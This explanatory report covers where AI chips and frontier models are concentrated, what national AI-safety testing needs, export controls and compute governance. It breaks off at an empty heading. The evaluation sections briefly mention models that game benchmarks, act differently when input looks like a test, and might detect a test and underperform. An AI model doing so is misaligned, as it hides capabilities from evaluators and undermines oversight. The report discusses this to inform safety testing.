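# Compute Concentration, Access to Frontier AI and Unequal Capacity for AI Safety

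## What does a country need in order to evaluate and respond to AI risks?

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It comes from specialised chips in data centres, and a few countries have most of those chips and most of the companies that build the most capable models. Governments elsewhere have to deal with the same models, because companies usually sell them in many countries. A country's safety capacity is its ability to test AI models, judge their risks, set and enforce rules, and respond to harm. People disagree about how much the location of compute determines that capacity, and the answer depends on what else safety work requires.

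### Models, chips and tests

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text, images or other data and can then perform many different tasks. To train it, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model and, when its output is wrong, adjusts the numbers (the weights, or parameters) that set the strength of the connections inside it. The first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of AI chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the scientific evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies. An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic used in training; the most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. A data centre is a large collection of networked computers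 that holds such chips and serves users remotely.

Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Developers measure and price it in tokens, units of text roughly as long as a short word. A single answer costs very little compared with a training run, but inference has become more important. Bengio and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress to letting models compute for longer before they answer. How capable a model appears therefore depends partly on how much compute the user uses to run it, which matters to anyone who wants to test one.

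A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some models are closed, meaning that outsiders can use them only through a service the developer controls, so the developer can withdraw the model or cut off a customer. Others are open-weight, meaning that anyone with suitable hardware can download the trained parameters and run them. The developer cannot recall these copies, and users can remove the safeguards more easily than in a closed model.

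An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. One common form is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Another is red-teaming, in which people or automated systems act as adversaries and search for weaknesses, changing their approach as they learn how the model behaves. Both use inference and do not require the tester to repeat the training, so a tester's compute needs are separate from a developer's.

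Even well-equipped evaluators get uncertain answers. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between a model's results in pre-release tests and its behaviour in real use. Models can sometimes use shortcuts to score well on multiple-choice benchmarks, and some behave differently when the input looks like a test. A red team that finds no problems has not shown that the risk is low, particularly if it had little time or restricted access.

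### Five ingredients of safety capacity

Safety capacity can be divided into five ingredients: skilled people, compute, access to the model, legal authority, and information about incidents and the means to act on it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists what an evaluation depends on: compute, access to the model, test data, tools, and the funding, agreements and institutions that keep all of these available. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a study with leaders in Beijing and Cambridge, rates 24 countries on 22 indicators, which range from standard-setting to public participation. The five ingredients cover more than the first list, which leaves out what happens after an evaluation, and are easier to use than the 22 indicators.

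A country needs skilled people to choose tests, build them and judge what the scores mean. Without them, a government may buy hardware that nobody uses or accept a developer's figures because no official can find the flaws in them. Fewer than 40% of the countries that the World Internet Conference assessed had relatively stable arrangements for red-teaming and similar testing. The Conference attributes the unevenness to the need for specialist teams, accumulated tools and sustained investment. Its ratings rest on public documents, so a government that tests models in secret would look weaker than it is.

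How testers get compute depends on whether the model is closed or open-weight. A closed model runs in the developer's data centre and testers pay by the token or use free credits, while testers of an open-weight model must find the chips to run it. In both cases, testers who are short of compute make fewer attempts, cut them off sooner and cannot repeat the tests when the next version appears. All twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues examined relied on time-limited resources. One of them, the language benchmark IrokoBench, drew on five sources, each requiring a separate application.

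Testers can have different kinds of access to a model. Black-box access lets them send inputs and read outputs. White-box access lets them examine the model's internal parameters and activations (the values it computes on the way to an answer). Pre-release access lets them test the model before customers have it. Testers cannot evaluate a model without access, and if they get access late, the test comes after the decision it might have influenced. None of the five African benchmarking projects that Adan and colleagues studied documented access to a proprietary model's internals or to an unreleased version. Developers decide who gets access and can withdraw it.

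A government with the first three ingredients but no legal authority can produce findings that a developer is free to ignore. Bengio and colleagues report that most AI risk management is still voluntary, and that there is no established way to check, before release, a developer's own judgement that a risk is acceptable. Passing a law is only part of the remedy, because an official could have legal power and still not know what to demand. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) discusses a Nigerian bill that calls for risk assessment but does not sort risks into levels and has few technical specifications.

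Finally, once a model is in use, a government needs to hear about failures and misuse from operators, companies and other countries, and it needs people with the authority and equipment to contain the damage. Otherwise the same failure can recur in several organisations before anyone connects the cases. Reporting is a common weakness. In the World Internet Conference study, 16 of the 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements for setting standards, but only six had them for reporting incidents and near misses. A shortage of chips is unlikely to explain the difference, since a reporting system needs very few.

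### A ministry and its electricity network

In a hypothetical case, the energy ministry of a country of ten million people learns that a foreign company will release a new closed model in two months and advertises the model's skill at finding software flaws. The minister asks whether the model could help someone attack the electricity network.

The question is too vague to test. Officials first need a threat model, which describes the steps an attacker would take to cause a blackout. For example, an attacker might move from a grid operator's office network into its control network, then send false commands to a substation. Developing the threat model takes engineers who know the grid and specialists who know how intruders work. Both will want records of past break-ins, so incident information is needed at the start as well as at the end. Officials also need a point of comparison, because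 criminals with ordinary tools can already carry out some of these steps. The minister should care about how much further the AI model would take them, which Bengio and colleagues call marginal risk.

The team tests the model on a copy of part of the control network, because nobody would let it attack the live grid. They build the copy on ordinary computers, plant known weaknesses in it, and break the attack route into 40 tasks with a rule for deciding whether an attempt has succeeded. This takes skilled people, a modest amount of computing, and drawings and settings from the grid operator, which the ministry may have to use its legal powers to get.

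Next, the team needs access to the model. Before release, it can get access only if the company agrees. After release, the ministry could buy access like any customer, but the public version may refuse requests that look like attacks. Refusals are evidence about the safeguards but reveal little about what the model could do for someone who got round them. To measure that, the team needs a version with the safeguards lowered, which only the developer can supply. The closed model also runs in the developer's data centre, so any task based on the national grid sends information about the grid to a foreign company's computers. The ministry must either trust the company with that information, remove the sensitive details and accept a less realistic test, or ask for a copy of the model on hardware the ministry controls.

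Each task has to be run many times. Suppose the model can complete a particular task once in every twenty attempts. A tester who makes only a few attempts would probably miss this ability, but an attacker who keeps trying could still use it. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5% for one attempt, about 72% for 25 and about 95% for 59. Running forty tasks 59 times each takes 2,360 runs, or 4.72 billion tokens at two million tokens a run. The runs use the developer's chips, so the ministry doesn't need a data centre, but it does need a budget (or free credits) and a usage limit high enough to finish them. Using fewer or shorter attempts to save money makes the model look safer than it is.

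Suppose the model completes 31 of the 40 tasks, compared with 22 for people using ordinary tools, but never completes the whole route unaided. This result may overstate what the model could do on the real network, where alarms and engineers might detect an intrusion. It may also understate the model's ability, if the model detected the test and underperformed, or if better software tools would have let it finish the route. With black-box access, the team cannot look inside the model to find out. Interpreting the result requires experienced people more than anything else, and two competent teams could disagree.

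If the ministry is worried, its options depend on the law. A regulator with power over foreign developers could demand stronger safeguards or hold up the sale. Without that power, the ministry can send its findings to the company and ask for these measures. Whatever the developer replies, domestic law may well allow the ministry to order the grid operators to repair the weaknesses on the route and cut unnecessary remote connections.

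Four months after the model's release, an operator notices strange commands at a substation. If the operator has a duty to report them and the ministry has investigators on call, other operators can be warned the same day. Establishing whether the model played any part is harder, because the evidence may be in the developer's usage records in another jurisdiction. The people able to close the attacker's account may be there too.

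The ministry needs compute for the copy of the network and for the test runs, and it can rent both. It is harder to get the developer's consent and to find people who understand both power grids and AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision), because there are few of them. With an open-weight model, the ministry could start on release day without asking permission, keep its grid data at home and remove the safeguards itself, but it would have to supply the chips.

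### From laboratories to countries

The idea that unequal compute leads to unequal scrutiny started in computer science. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) described a "compute divide" between firms and universities. Part of its evidence was a count of deep-learning papers at ten leading AI conferences. The share with an author from a firm rose steadily, and faster after 2012, with large technology companies accounting for most of the rise. Paper counts are only indirect evidence of unequal compute. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) gave more direct evidence, finding that industry-only teams accounted for about 81% of large-scale model training in 2022. The question in its subtitle is whether the divide threatens academic scrutiny as well as academic contribution. This matters for safety because universities that cannot work at the companies' scale may also be unable to check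 the companies' claims. The divide looked narrower in China, where state-sponsored laboratories received generous funding and compute, so public policy can evidently alter it.

In 2023 governments began to do some of that checking themselves and opened the first safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. Adan and colleagues observe that this first wave placed standing evaluation capacity in a few high-income countries.

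The international reports that followed that year's AI Safety Summit show the change under way. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) still used "compute divide" for the difference between industrial and academic laboratories. It treated the "global AI divide" between countries separately and listed limited computing power as one of several causes. The full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gave a section to the "AI R&D divide", the regional disparity in AI research and development, and identified unequal access to compute and the concentration of talent as main drivers. According to that section, no one knew whether new infrastructure in poorer countries would attract skilled people or go unused because there were too few of them. But the section is about the ability to build models, and its conclusions can't be assumed to apply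 to safety capacity. As the ministry's case suggests, a country that could never afford to train a frontier model might still be able to test one.

The 2026 edition has a narrower scope and no section on the R&D divide. Bengio and colleagues mention uneven governance capacity across countries as one of several problems that arise when a model built in one jurisdiction causes harm in another. They list compute among the reasons outsiders struggle to examine frontier models, along with undisclosed training data, unreliable tests, companies' more capable internal systems and laws that take years to write. They also describe developments that make AI development less dependent on large, centralised facilities. Developers can now train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, for instance, or spread a training run across several sites.

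### Two forms of the claim

The strong form of the claim is that the location of compute determines which countries have the capacity for AI safety. On this view, governments that host the chips and the companies can test models, regulate them and respond to harm, while other governments cannot until they have their own compute. *Compute as Power* (Connerly, 2026), an account of a meeting at Duke University, reports the premise that "whoever controls compute has leverage over everyone else." It asserts, without offering measurements, that researchers and governments without affordable compute cannot build, test or audit AI systems.

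The better argument for the strong form is that compute brings the other requirements with it, even if not every step of an evaluation uses many chips. Data centres and developers attract engineers, who then become available to the state. A government with a frontier company on its territory can summon the company's executives, inspect its premises and make pre-release access a condition of doing business. The *International AI Safety Report* offers some support for the point about engineers, noting that talent moves towards countries that already have an AI industry.

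The weak form of the claim is that compute is one of several constraints, and often not the limiting one. Okolo and Raji trace the disadvantage of what they call the Global Majority to poor access to schooling and the internet, the emigration of researchers and exclusion from rule-making, as well as to a lack of data centres. If they are right, the lack of compute may be as much a result of these conditions as a cause, and supplying chips would leave most of them unchanged.

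Adan and colleagues describe two cases that count against the strong form, though neither is decisive. In the first, hospitals in five African countries contributed scans to a Spanish-led study of AI for fetal ultrasound. The study ran on a single consumer-grade GPU, yet no African institution designed it or carried out the analysis, so hardware cannot have been the obstacle. However, the study did not test a frontier model, which could require more hardware. The second case comes from three joint exercises by national safety institutes, in which two members, Kenya and Canada, have no documented role in running the models. Canada is a rich country, but the records do not show whether it was unable to run them or preferred to do something else. Adan and colleagues use the term "control gap" for the position of contributors who have no say over priorities, methods and publication. They argue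 that these contributors would remain dependent even if they received more resources on the same terms. But they also find that evaluators worked most independently where they controlled their own compute, data and funding, which gives the strong form some support. They acknowledge that part of this link follows from how they define independence.

The World Internet Conference found that high-income countries were better prepared overall. This result is expected under both forms of the claim, because rich countries tend to have more chips, more specialists and more experienced regulators. A simple comparison of countries therefore does not show which form is right. Countries that have some of these resources but lack others are more informative. A country with large data centres and little ability to test or regulate would count against the strong form, and so would a country with few chips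 and a respected safety institute.

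## Where are the chips, data centres and frontier models?

Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. China comes second, with between a tenth and a fifth of total computing power, depending on the source and method. Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, and the companies that own most of them keep the numbers secret, so every figure is an estimate. Researchers have counted the places where customers can rent chips, added up the performance of known machines, traced shipments through customs records and estimated what each large company has bought. The results differ, partly because these methods measure different things.

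### Counting cloud regions

Cloud providers rent out computers over the internet and group their data centres into regions. Customers who want an AI chip must choose which region will supply it, so outsiders can see where a provider offers chips, but not how many it has. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) presents a first global map of rentable AI compute based on this information. In October 2023, the researchers went through the websites and customer interfaces of six large providers, three from the United States (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three from China (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). For each region, they recorded the country and which of five Nvidia chips it offered. They found three of the five, the V100 (2017), the A100 (2020) and the H100 (2023), which was then the most powerful for training. They also interviewed ten experts from policy,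 research and the cloud companies.

They found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, but only 101 of the regions, in 30 countries, offered any of these chips. The table below adds up their country figures.

| Location | Cloud regions | With any of the AI chips | With A100 | With H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 22 | 18 | 8 |
| China (mainland) | 36 | 27 | 9 | 0 |
| European Union | 29 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
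| India | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Latin America | 11 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Africa | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All others | 72 | 33 | 12 | 0 |

China had more regions with AI chips than the United States, but most of them offered only the oldest chip. The single African region with AI chips was in South Africa. The six in Latin America were in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Peru. (The paper's text gives Latin America five, but its country table adds up to six.)

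Lehdonvirta and his co-authors sorted countries by the best AI chip available to rent there from the six providers. The "Compute North" is the United States, China and 15 other countries with A100s or H100s, the chips most useful for training. India is the only one of the 15 that they place in the Global South. The "Compute South" is 13 countries that had only V100s, which may be too slow for training but were still adequate for inference. It includes Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa, but also Switzerland and Taiwan. Every other country is in the "Compute Desert", where the six providers rented out no AI chips.

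These lines were drawn because a state can enforce its rules most easily on facilities inside its territory. The division between North and South matters less for testing, since an evaluation uses inference and a tester can rent chips abroad. But a V100 was already six years old at the time of the census, and it has become less useful for running large new models since.

The census counts each region once, whether it holds a hundred chips or a hundred thousand. The interviewees generally agreed that American regions probably had more chips of any given type, so counting chips would show a wider gap than counting regions. The census also leaves out private clusters, government machines and chips not made by Nvidia. Finland falls in the Compute Desert even though it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AI-capable AMD chips. The groups also change quickly. The United Arab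 Emirates had three cloud regions and none of the listed chips in 2023, but two years later it announced one of the world's largest AI campuses.

### Adding up computing power

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, adds up chips of different speeds in its *AI Chip Owners* database by converting them to H100-equivalents. A chip's value in this unit is its peak speed at a standard kind of low-precision arithmetic divided by the H100's speed at the same task. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit ignores memory and software, which can matter as much as speed to anyone using the chip.

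*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the measured performance of AI supercomputers, which are large groups of AI chips that work together, and China had 15%. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* gives similar shares for May 2025 and adds that Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in high-performance computing, now play marginal roles. The data covered only an estimated 10–20% of world capacity because the researchers relied on what owners had made public. The shares hold worldwide only if the missing supercomputers are split among countries in the same way as the known ones, and they may understate China's share. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because of limited coverage and the secrecy around China's computing infrastructure.

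Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate that does not depend on announcements. It uses a database, last updated in November 2026, that combines customs records with data on domestic chip production. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so. Because this includes Europe, Japan, South Korea, the Gulf states and Southeast Asia, the shares of Africa, Latin America and India must be small, although the total does not show how small.

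The American share of new computing power has been rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch's yearly figures, puts it at 60–63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips, but they were slower on average and supplied less than 10% of the computing power. China's share therefore looks almost twice as large when measured by chips instead of computing power, and China ranks ahead of the United States when measured by number of cloud regions.

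Measurements also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If growth were always that fast, the latest twelve months would account for about 60% of all the computing power ever sold. The machines that the Oxford researchers mapped in October 2023 can therefore only be a small part of what exists now.

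China's share is the least certain of the large ones, partly because of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents entered China illegally through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in the country. Customs records can reveal some of this traffic. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

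The second reason is that Chinese companies rent chips in other countries. A map of chip locations counts those chips in the host country, although Chinese developers use them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to include both smuggled and rented chips. One author counted supply, another worked backwards from what Chinese models would need, and both arrived at roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk is confident only that the number is right to within a factor of ten. Epoch put the world total at more than 15 million in January 2026, as The Decoder reported in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If both figures are for about the same date, Chinese companies had access to a little under a fifth of the world's AI compute, nearly twice the share that Epoch's import data place inside China.

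### Electrical power and ownership

Electrical power is another measure, and it is hard to hide because a large data centre needs a grid connection. The same January estimate put the power demand of all the world's AI chips at more than 10 gigawatts, roughly double New York City's consumption, or about 670 watts per H100-equivalent. Power is a poor guide to performance unless the types of chip are known, because newer chips do more calculations with the same electricity. A data centre's total demand can also be much higher than that of its chips, because cooling and other equipment need power too.

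Plans for new data centres are usually given in gigawatts, and they can be a misleading guide to the compute a country has now. The campus that the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 for Abu Dhabi has a planned size of five gigawatts, about half the power that all AI chips needed at the start of 2026, but it adds nothing to the country's compute until its chips are installed. Counts of data centres can also mislead. The United States has nearly 5,500, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*, but many of these hold ordinary servers for websites and company records.

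Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The total American share must be higher, since the five do not include SpaceX, whose Colossus 2 in Tennessee is the largest AI data centre in the world. Some American-owned chips are in other countries and count towards the host country's share when compute is measured by location. The large cloud companies also rent much of their capacity to others, so a chip's owner is not always its user.

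The Oxford group's follow-up, *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), examined ownership across nine cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. It divides "compute sovereignty", a country's control over the compute it depends on, into three questions: how much AI compute is on the country's territory, which country the owners of the data centres come from, and which country the makers of the chips come from. A government could be satisfied with the answer to the first question but have no domestic company that owns the data centres or makes the chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, a news report on the study, describes infrastructure that is clustered in a few places, comes from a few cloud companies and depends on one chip maker for nearly all its processors. Hardly any country apart from the United States therefore has sovereignty by the third measure, and most countries in the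 Compute North lack it too.

### Where the models come from

The most capable models come from even fewer countries than the chips. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, charts the number of notable new language models in 2024–25 using Epoch's data. Epoch counts a model as notable if it set a record on a recognised benchmark or stands out for its use, citations or historical importance. The United States had 104, China 62, South Korea nine, the rest of Europe six and the United Kingdom two. The United States and China together account for about 91% of the models in the chart, which includes none from India, Africa or Latin America.

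Counting models gives a small model the same weight as a frontier model. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* instead adds up the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch's database, and finds that the United States and China now account for nearly all of it. The chart leaves out models without a published compute estimate and divides a model with developers in several countries equally among those countries, but neither choice is likely to hide a large third producer. Private companies dominate in both countries. Industry now produces over 90% of notable models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

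China produced about a third of the notable models in the MUFG chart with about a tenth of the chips' computing power. This is partly because the chart counts small models and partly because Chinese developers rent compute abroad. They may also learn from American models. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), an investor briefing, reports an analysis by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which found that a sixteenfold American advantage in training compute would ordinarily produce a lead of about 13 months. The Institute estimates that Chinese developers recover roughly half of that by training on the outputs of American models, which leaves a lead of about six and a half months. Such estimates depend on how capability is measured, but if this one is even roughly right, a large difference in compute has produced a fairly small difference in models. Countries with much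 less compute than China have not come as close to the United States. India, for instance, had one cloud region with A100s in 2023 and no entry in the MUFG count.

### Money, electricity and chip supply

Spending is the simplest cause of the concentration. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five large American cloud companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, compared with about $102 billion for the major Chinese companies. Few governments could match even the Chinese figure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that, if current trends continue, the leading machine of 2030 will cost $200 billion in hardware alone, contain two million chips and need nine gigawatts of power.

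A company with enough money could build data centres almost anywhere. Lehdonvirta and colleagues give several reasons why the cloud companies put their best chips in the United States. Nvidia is based there and has its strongest distribution networks there, so new chips may arrive first. The first large group of model developers was also there, and training works best with many chips in one place. Once the providers had built these large sites, developers elsewhere could use them remotely for training with little loss of speed, so the providers had much less reason to build more. Distance matters more for inference, because users of a voice assistant, for example, notice the delay if the server is far away. Since inference benefits from nearby servers and can run on older chips, those chips are spread more evenly around the world.

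The gap should narrow as chips reach other markets if its main cause is slow distribution, but last if the main cause is early advantage and economies of scale. The yearly import figures fit the second explanation better, since the American share of new computing power rose from about 60% to 78%, though export controls and the spending boom would also have raised that share. Law and politics can counteract this concentration. Japan, France and the United Kingdom each had as many regions with A100s as with V100s in 2023, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that this was because developers there could not or would not send certain data to the United States.

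Electricity limits the United States more than China. According to SAN, China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, ten times the 54 gigawatts added in the United States. Yet China is not gaining share, as it would be if power were the scarcest input. Elsewhere, power can be the first obstacle. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026) that India's main question is whether it can modernise its grid enough to host compute.

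China is short of chips. Nvidia designs most of the best AI chips, and Stanford HAI reports that almost all the computing power behind notable models comes from chips made by one Taiwanese company. Although Taiwan makes these chips, the Oxford census found only one region there with AI chips, all of them V100s. China's main domestic supplier, Huawei, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory. One of its data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

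Even buyers who face no export restrictions now have to compete for chips. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that chip production is limiting how fast AI compute can grow in 2026, since new factories take years to build. It warns that rising prices could shut out researchers and scientists. A small public institute would face the same risk, because it would be bidding against companies that order hundreds of thousands of chips.

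### American export policy

The United States can decide where many of these chips go, because its export controls cover foreign sales of the most advanced ones. It has restricted sales to China since 2022, and when Nvidia designed slower chips to comply, it soon restricted those too. The Oxford census found no H100s in Chinese cloud regions, which suggests that the controls worked, at least in the open market. The controls don't explain why most other countries also had older chips, since those countries were free to buy new ones.

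In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to control the distribution of chips worldwide with the AI Diffusion Rule, which also covered the parameters of some closed models. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes the rule's three groups of countries. The United States and 18 allies could receive unlimited quantities of advanced chips. China and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect a refusal. All the rest, including most of the Global South, would have been in a middle group, each with a default limit of 790 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip speed in American export rules. That is about 49,000 H100s, or a third of one per cent of the world's AI compute a year later. A country could as much as double its limit by giving Washington security commitments.

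The rule would have made the unequal distribution of chips official policy, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it and turned to promoting exports. An executive order of July 2025, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, set up a programme to sell packages of American chips, models and applications abroad. Such a package gives the buyer compute on its territory, but the owners and chip makers may remain American, so it would improve a country's position on only the first of the three sovereignty questions. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also relaxed policy on China by allowing case-by-case review of sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, a more capable successor to the H100.

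A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tightened the government's controls again, this time on rented compute, and formally abolished the Diffusion Rule, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It requires a licence for advanced chips going to a data centre anywhere that will supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The requirement can also apply to chips a data centre already has, if the owner starts renting them to such a company.

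The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Fedasiuk explains that the four Asian countries had become hubs for chips bound for China, or for chips that Chinese developers rent there. His example is servers in Thailand that the White House says the Chinese company Moonshot used to train its Kimi K3 model. China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded. Fedasiuk is less sure why Brazil is on the list, but points to its large computing sector and its weak rules on disclosing who owns a business. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, where some approved organisations are exempt.

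In the five listed countries, American companies that meet reporting requirements do not need the licence. Domestic companies and governments do, so the rule may slow their purchases more than those of American companies. If so, these countries could host more compute but fall further behind in how much they own. The licences are too new for there to be evidence on whether this is happening.

Also in November, the United States gathered partners for a ceremony under Pax Silica, an initiative the Trump administration launched in 2025 to secure the supply of technology for AI. Several members, including the United Arab Emirates, signed a San Francisco Declaration. According to The National, an Emirati newspaper, the declaration is about protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure from theft, illicit transfer and hostile buyers. Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar,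 Singapore and the United Kingdom also attended. The newspaper's account mentions no African or Latin American participant and no promise of chips to members. Taking part does not guarantee easier access to chips, since the November rule requires licences for both Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

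## What powers does hosting data centres give a government?

A government that wants to regulate AI can give orders to developers on its territory. Most governments do not host the developers they want to regulate, and some researchers have suggested that they could act through data centres instead, because data centres are subject to the law of the country that hosts them.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest statement of this idea, which researchers call compute governance. Its nineteen authors, who worked at OpenAI, universities and research institutes, argue that compute is easier to control than data, algorithms and skilled people, the other things a developer needs.

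### Why compute is easier to control

Their argument rests on four properties of compute, the first of which is detectability. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and a site of that size usually needs a planning permit and is likely to show up in satellite images. An owner could still hide such a cluster underground or inside another industrial site. A picture of the building also does not show which models run there, or whether it is used for AI.

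Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it. Anyone who wants to run a model must own or rent chips, and whoever holds the chips can cut off a renter. But anyone can copy an algorithm once it is public. The American government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Compute is quantifiable, meaning that officials can count chips, look up their speed and memory, and write a rule that applies above a certain total. They could not do the same with talent, because even the usual measures of it, such as citation counts, are poor.

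The last property is a concentrated supply chain. Nvidia relies on its Taiwanese manufacturer, which depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. A new supplier would need many years and billions of dollars to enter, so a buyer whom these companies refuse has few alternatives. Unlike the other three properties, this one gives power to the countries where the suppliers are, and a country that only hosts a data centre gains no power from it.

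A trained model offers a regulator almost none of these advantages. It is a file that a thief can copy, and a single copy runs on relatively few chips. Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments cannot rely only on rules about model use, because governments will not find every copy and because a model's output (such as the design of a computer virus) can do damage far from where the model runs. Training a frontier model is much harder to conceal than running one.

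### What a state can do with it

Sastry and colleagues describe three uses of compute in governing AI: visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility is knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. An American executive order of 2023 required companies to report the location and total computing power of large clusters, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Norway requires data-centre operators to register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads, according to Lehdonvirta and colleagues. Cloud companies often know how much compute each customer uses, because they bill by the chip-hour. They may also be able to tell training from inference without reading a customer's data, since a cluster serving users constantly exchanges traffic with the internet, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored on site.

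Allocation means deciding who gets compute. Governments do this when they subsidise researchers or block exports to a rival. A more radical proposal is a public reserve that would buy most new AI chips and release them faster or slower, depending on whether safety work was keeping up. Sastry and colleagues admit that this would be expensive and would give the officials in charge a lot of power.

Enforcement means preventing or punishing violations. A regulator could require cloud companies to cut off a customer who breaks the rules, or to demand audit results before a large deployment. Other proposals would build the rules into the hardware. A chip might stop working when its digital licence expired, or a large training run might start only after several parties had approved it with cryptographic signatures. Sastry and colleagues call these mechanisms unproven and warn that attackers could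 take over a remote off-switch.

The theory has limits even where the technology works. The amount of compute is a reasonable guide to the risk of a general-purpose model, but a small specialised model can be dangerous too, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Monitoring can expose trade secrets and private activity. The researchers who set out these measures disagree about which would be desirable. With most of these tools, a government can learn only who is computing and how much, not whether the resulting model is dangerous.

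### One inspection order in three countries

Lehdonvirta and colleagues draw a geographical conclusion from the theory. If governments can regulate AI through compute, what they can do depends on which chips they host. In the Compute North, a government could intervene before training begins. In the Compute South, it could decide which finished models may run locally, but would have less influence on how developers make them. Countries in the Compute Desert would have to use other means. (A later Oxford count, which ITPro reports, found training infrastructure in 24 countries.)

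Suppose three governments, one from each group, issue the same order. It forbids anyone to train or run a model above a certain size until inspectors have seen a description of the training data and the developer's plans for safety tests.

In the country with training chips, the order goes to the company that runs the data centre. Before a large job starts, the company asks the customer to show the inspectors' approval, and it does not run the job without it. If the customer disguises a large job as several small ones, the chip-hours on the bills may reveal it. The inspectors can ask for dangerous material to be removed from the training data, which is much easier before training than after. They would need a further order to test what the model can do, because it does not exist yet.

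The developer can also take the job to another country. Distance makes little difference to training, according to the Oxford interviews, so a host's power depends on how hard its chips are to replace. The United States has most of the world's AI compute and could expect developers to comply. A country with one modest cluster would probably lose the customer and learn nothing about the model.

A country that hosts inference chips receives the model already trained, so its government cannot change how the developer trained it. The government can tell the data centre not to load the model, or to disconnect it and keep the usage logs. The developer might then serve the same customers from a neighbouring country, with slightly slower answers. To prevent that, the government would have to block the foreign service or forbid its own businesses to buy it, and it could do either without hosting any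 chips. Hosting gives it more power over services that need a nearby server, and over customers whose data must stay in the country.

The third country has no data centre to receive the order. Its government can send the order to the developer's headquarters abroad, but courts there may not enforce it. The government can still tell its hospitals and banks not to use the model, or fine the developer's local sales office if there is one. Lehdonvirta and colleagues expect rich countries in this position to manage, since they can put diplomatic pressure on host countries or build public data centres, but see few prospects for poorer countries.

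The conclusion rests on legal principle and a map of where chips are located, not on cases in which a host government stopped a training run. It is convincing for inference, although the power it describes is modest. For training, it probably holds only for countries with a large share of the world's chips, or for groups of hosts that agree on the same rules.

### Host, owner and chip maker

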